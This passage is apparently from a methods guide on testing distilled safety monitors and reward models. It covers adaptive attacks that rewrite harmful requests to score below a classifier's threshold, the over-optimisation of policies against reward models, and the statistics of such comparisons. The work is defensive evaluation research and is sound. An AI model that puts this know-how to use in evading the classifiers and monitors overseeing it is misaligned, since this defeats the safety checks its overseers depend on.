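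*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen published defences by looking for a reason each might fail and designing an attack around it. A distilled monitor needs the same kind of test, with an attack optimised against its own score.

Replaying attacks still helps find where a failure came from. Suppose a direct search finds 100 harmful prompts that get past the student, and 70 of them also get past the ensemble. Those 70 exploit errors the two share, while the other 30 exploit errors the student made in imitating the ensemble. Replaying the ensemble's failures on the student shows how many of them also get past the student.

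*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that attacks can transfer between models trained towards similar robust behaviour, even if nobody designed them to transfer. It argues that detectors are unlikely to share weaknesses in this way, because they behave like ordinary binary classifiers. So a safety classifier may survive replayed attacks just because its weaknesses differ from those of the model the attacks were made for.

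### Making the attacks equally strong

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For the ensemble, this means the attacker can follow the aggregate score and see every member. The study should also state the attacker's goal and what the attacker may change. For a safety classifier, the goal might be to rewrite a harmful request so that it scores below the threshold but still asks for the same thing.

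An attack that works badly on one system biases the comparison. Uesato and colleagues call the errors that exist but that an attack fails to find the model's *obscurity* to that attack:

obscurity = error under the worst allowed input − error under the attack used

Suppose the strongest possible attack would succeed 40% of the time against the baseline, 30% against the ensemble and 38% against the student. The retained share is then (40 − 38)/(40 − 30), or 0.2. If the student's gradients are hard to follow, so that the attack used succeeds only 33% of the time, the measured share rises to 0.7. A weak attack on the ensemble lowers the measured share, because it exaggerates the advantage the student has to match.

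Several checks from Carlini and colleagues help to find weak attacks:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished searching.
- Add an attack that uses only the monitor's outputs. It should rarely succeed where an attack using gradients fails.
- Include an attack that the developer didn't use in training, since a model can learn to resist one particular method.
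- Count a request as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Two attacks that each succeed on 20% of requests could together break anything from 20% to 40%.

Uesato and colleagues applied the second check to an adversarially trained image classifier. Its accuracy was 47% under a gradient attack and 51% under an attack that estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs. The second attack succeeded and the first failed on only 0.2% of images, so the gradient attack is less likely to have missed many errors.

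The study should repeat the attacks with different limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per request, because a student might keep the ensemble's advantage only against short searches. Each system should face the same number of attempts. If attackers were given equal computing time instead, they would get fewer attempts against the ensemble because it takes more compute to run, which could make it look more robust than it is.

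### Optimising against a reward model

For best-of-n selection, all the systems can score the same stored responses. Coste and colleagues used a method that also reuses those responses for every value of n. They ranked N responses to a prompt from the lowest monitor score to the highest and calculated

expected quality of best-of-n = Σ (from i = n to N) [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × qᵢ

where qᵢ is the reference's score for the response in position i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that response i has the highest monitor score among n responses drawn at random.

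For example, suppose a monitor ranks four responses whose true qualities, from lowest-ranked to highest-ranked, are 1, 2, 4 and 3. The expected quality is 2.5 for n = 1, 3.17 for n = 2, 3.25 for n = 3 and 3 for n = 4. Quality falls at n = 4 because the monitor ranks the response of quality 3 above the response of quality 4. In a real study, researchers can compare the value of n at which quality starts to fall for each system. Large searches take a lot of computing even with reuse. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

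For reinforcement learning, each system needs its own policy, trained from the same starting point. The comparison should use policies at equal KL divergence from that starting point, not equal penalty weight. If a student's scores are spread twice as widely as the ensemble's, the same penalty weight restrains the student's policy half as much.

### A reference that none of the systems learned from

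A person or a model has to judge whether a high-scoring response is really good, or whether a rewritten request is still harmful. If the judge is one of the teachers, or a model trained on the same labels, it may miss the mistakes the test is meant to find.

Afrin and Shihab suggest tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests. These tasks are useful only if the policy sometimes succeeds at them. In their experiments, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37% of a set of school mathematics problems but none of the programming tasks, so the programming tests couldn't distinguish a good choice from a bad one. Open-ended answers need human judges or a separate reward model, and both make errors.

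Even random errors in the reference can be misleading. Suppose the reference's score for each response is the true quality plus an error η with variance τ². A researcher estimates each member's error by subtracting the reference's score, and gets eⱼ − η instead of eⱼ. The same η appears in every member's estimated error. If it is independent of the members' own errors, then

cov(eⱼ − η, eₖ − η) = cov(eⱼ, eₖ) + τ²

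The noise therefore looks exactly like an error that all the members share, even though it has no effect on how much they disagree. If every member's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the correlation appears to be

(ρσ² + τ²) / (σ² + τ²)

If σ² = 1, τ² = 0.5 and the true ρ is 0.2, ρ appears to be 0.47. An ensemble of five that is equivalent to 2.8 independent members would then seem equivalent to only 1.7, and a developer might wrongly decide that it had little protection worth distilling.

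A second reference corrects this. Let its error be η₂, and call the first reference's error η₁. Comparing one member's error under the first reference with another's under the second gives

cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = cov(eⱼ, eₖ)

Using the same model for j and k gives that model's error variance, so the formula also works for the student and the baseline. In practice, a researcher can take two responses to each prompt and calculate how much the monitor's score minus the reference's score changes from one response to the other. Calling this change Δ₁ for the first reference and Δ₂ for the second,

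estimated error variance = average over prompts of (Δ₁ × Δ₂) / 2

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes any offset that applies to the whole prompt. The monitor's scores must first be on the same scale as the references' scores.

Afrin and Shihab checked the correction on simulated scores in which the ensemble's true error variance was 0.625. As the noise variance rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one reference grew from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two references stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

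The correction assumes that, for a given prompt, the references' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the monitors' errors. Without independence, the full expression is

cov(eⱼ, eₖ) − cov(eⱼ, η₂) − cov(η₁, eₖ) + cov(η₁, η₂)

If the members and both references all overrate long answers by the same amount, that bias adds equally to all four terms and cancels out, so the estimate omits the shared error that matters most. Two reward models from different companies may still share such a bias, so an exact answer check and a human judgement would be a safer pair of references.

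Real references can also disagree badly. Afrin and Shihab compared the rankings of two reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. The correlation between the rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one model ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. Because of this disagreement, Afrin and Shihab validated the correction only in simulation.

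Independent noise distorts the retained share less than it distorts the estimated correlation. If the share is calculated from error variances, the noise adds the same τ² to the variances of the baseline, the ensemble and the student, so τ² cancels when one variance is subtracted from another. The noise still makes the differences harder to measure.

### How many trials the retained share needs

Suppose an attacker gets 40% of harmful requests past the baseline, 30% past the ensemble and 33% past the student. The retained share is

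(40 − 33) / (40 − 30) = 0.7

Each trial is one harmful request that the attacker may rewrite up to the full budget. With 500 independent trials per system, the standard error of the 10-point difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 500 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 500) = 0.03

or 3 points. The 7-point difference has almost the same standard error, so its 95% interval runs from about 1 point to 13. Dividing one uncertain difference by another makes matters worse. For n trials per system, the standard error of the retained share R is approximately

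√[((1 − R)² × v_b + v_s + R² × v_e) / n] / D

where v_b, v_s and v_e are p(1 − p) for the baseline, student and ensemble, p is the attack's success rate against each, and D is the ensemble's advantage, here 0.10. The intervals below use Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio whose denominator is also uncertain.

| Trials per system | Standard error of the share | 95% interval |
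|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 1.43 |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| 3,500 | 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.91 |
| 14,000 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

With 500 trials, the results could be consistent both with the student having kept almost none of the ensemble's advantage and with it being more robust than the ensemble. About 3,500 trials would be enough to show that it probably kept more than half of the advantage. At 1,000 attempts per request, each system would have to score up to 3.5 million inputs. If the ensemble's advantage were 5 points instead of 10, the study would need roughly four times as many trials.

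Testing all the systems on the same requests reduces the number of requests needed, because some are hard to disguise whichever monitor reads them. If the outcomes for any two systems have a correlation of 0.6, about 1,400 requests give the same precision as 3,500 independent trials. A reference that mislabels 10% of outcomes in each direction doesn't change the expected share, but the study then needs about 1.6 times as many trials.

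These calculations describe one trained student. Another student distilled from the same ensemble with a different random seed could behave differently, and testing the first student on more requests doesn't measure that variation. Afrin and Shihab make this point about their own small experiment, which compared two ways of choosing training data using three pairs of training runs. The differences within the pairs were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, giving a 95% interval for the mean from −0.023 to 0.069. With only three pairs, the exact test they used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, however large the differences are. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

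### What a report should state

A report on a distilled monitor should give these results for all the systems, along with the attack budgets and the number of students trained:

- **Agreement on ordinary inputs.** For a reward model, this means how often the student and the ensemble rank two responses to the same prompt in the same order. Correlating scores across different prompts can be misleading, because two monitors may agree about which prompts are easy and still choose different responses.
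- **Agreement on optimised inputs.** The same measure should be repeated on inputs found by attacking the student and, separately, on inputs found by attacking the ensemble. If agreement falls from 98% on ordinary inputs to 60% on those found by attacking the student, the search is finding imitation errors.
- **Robustness at an equal false-positive rate.** A student can seem robust merely because it blocks more of everything. Each system therefore needs its own threshold, chosen so that all of them refuse the same share of harmless requests, and the attacks should start only after the thresholds are fixed. Low rates need large samples. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless requests produce only about 10 false alarms, with a standard error of about 3. The report should then give the attack success rates at each budget and the retained share with its interval.
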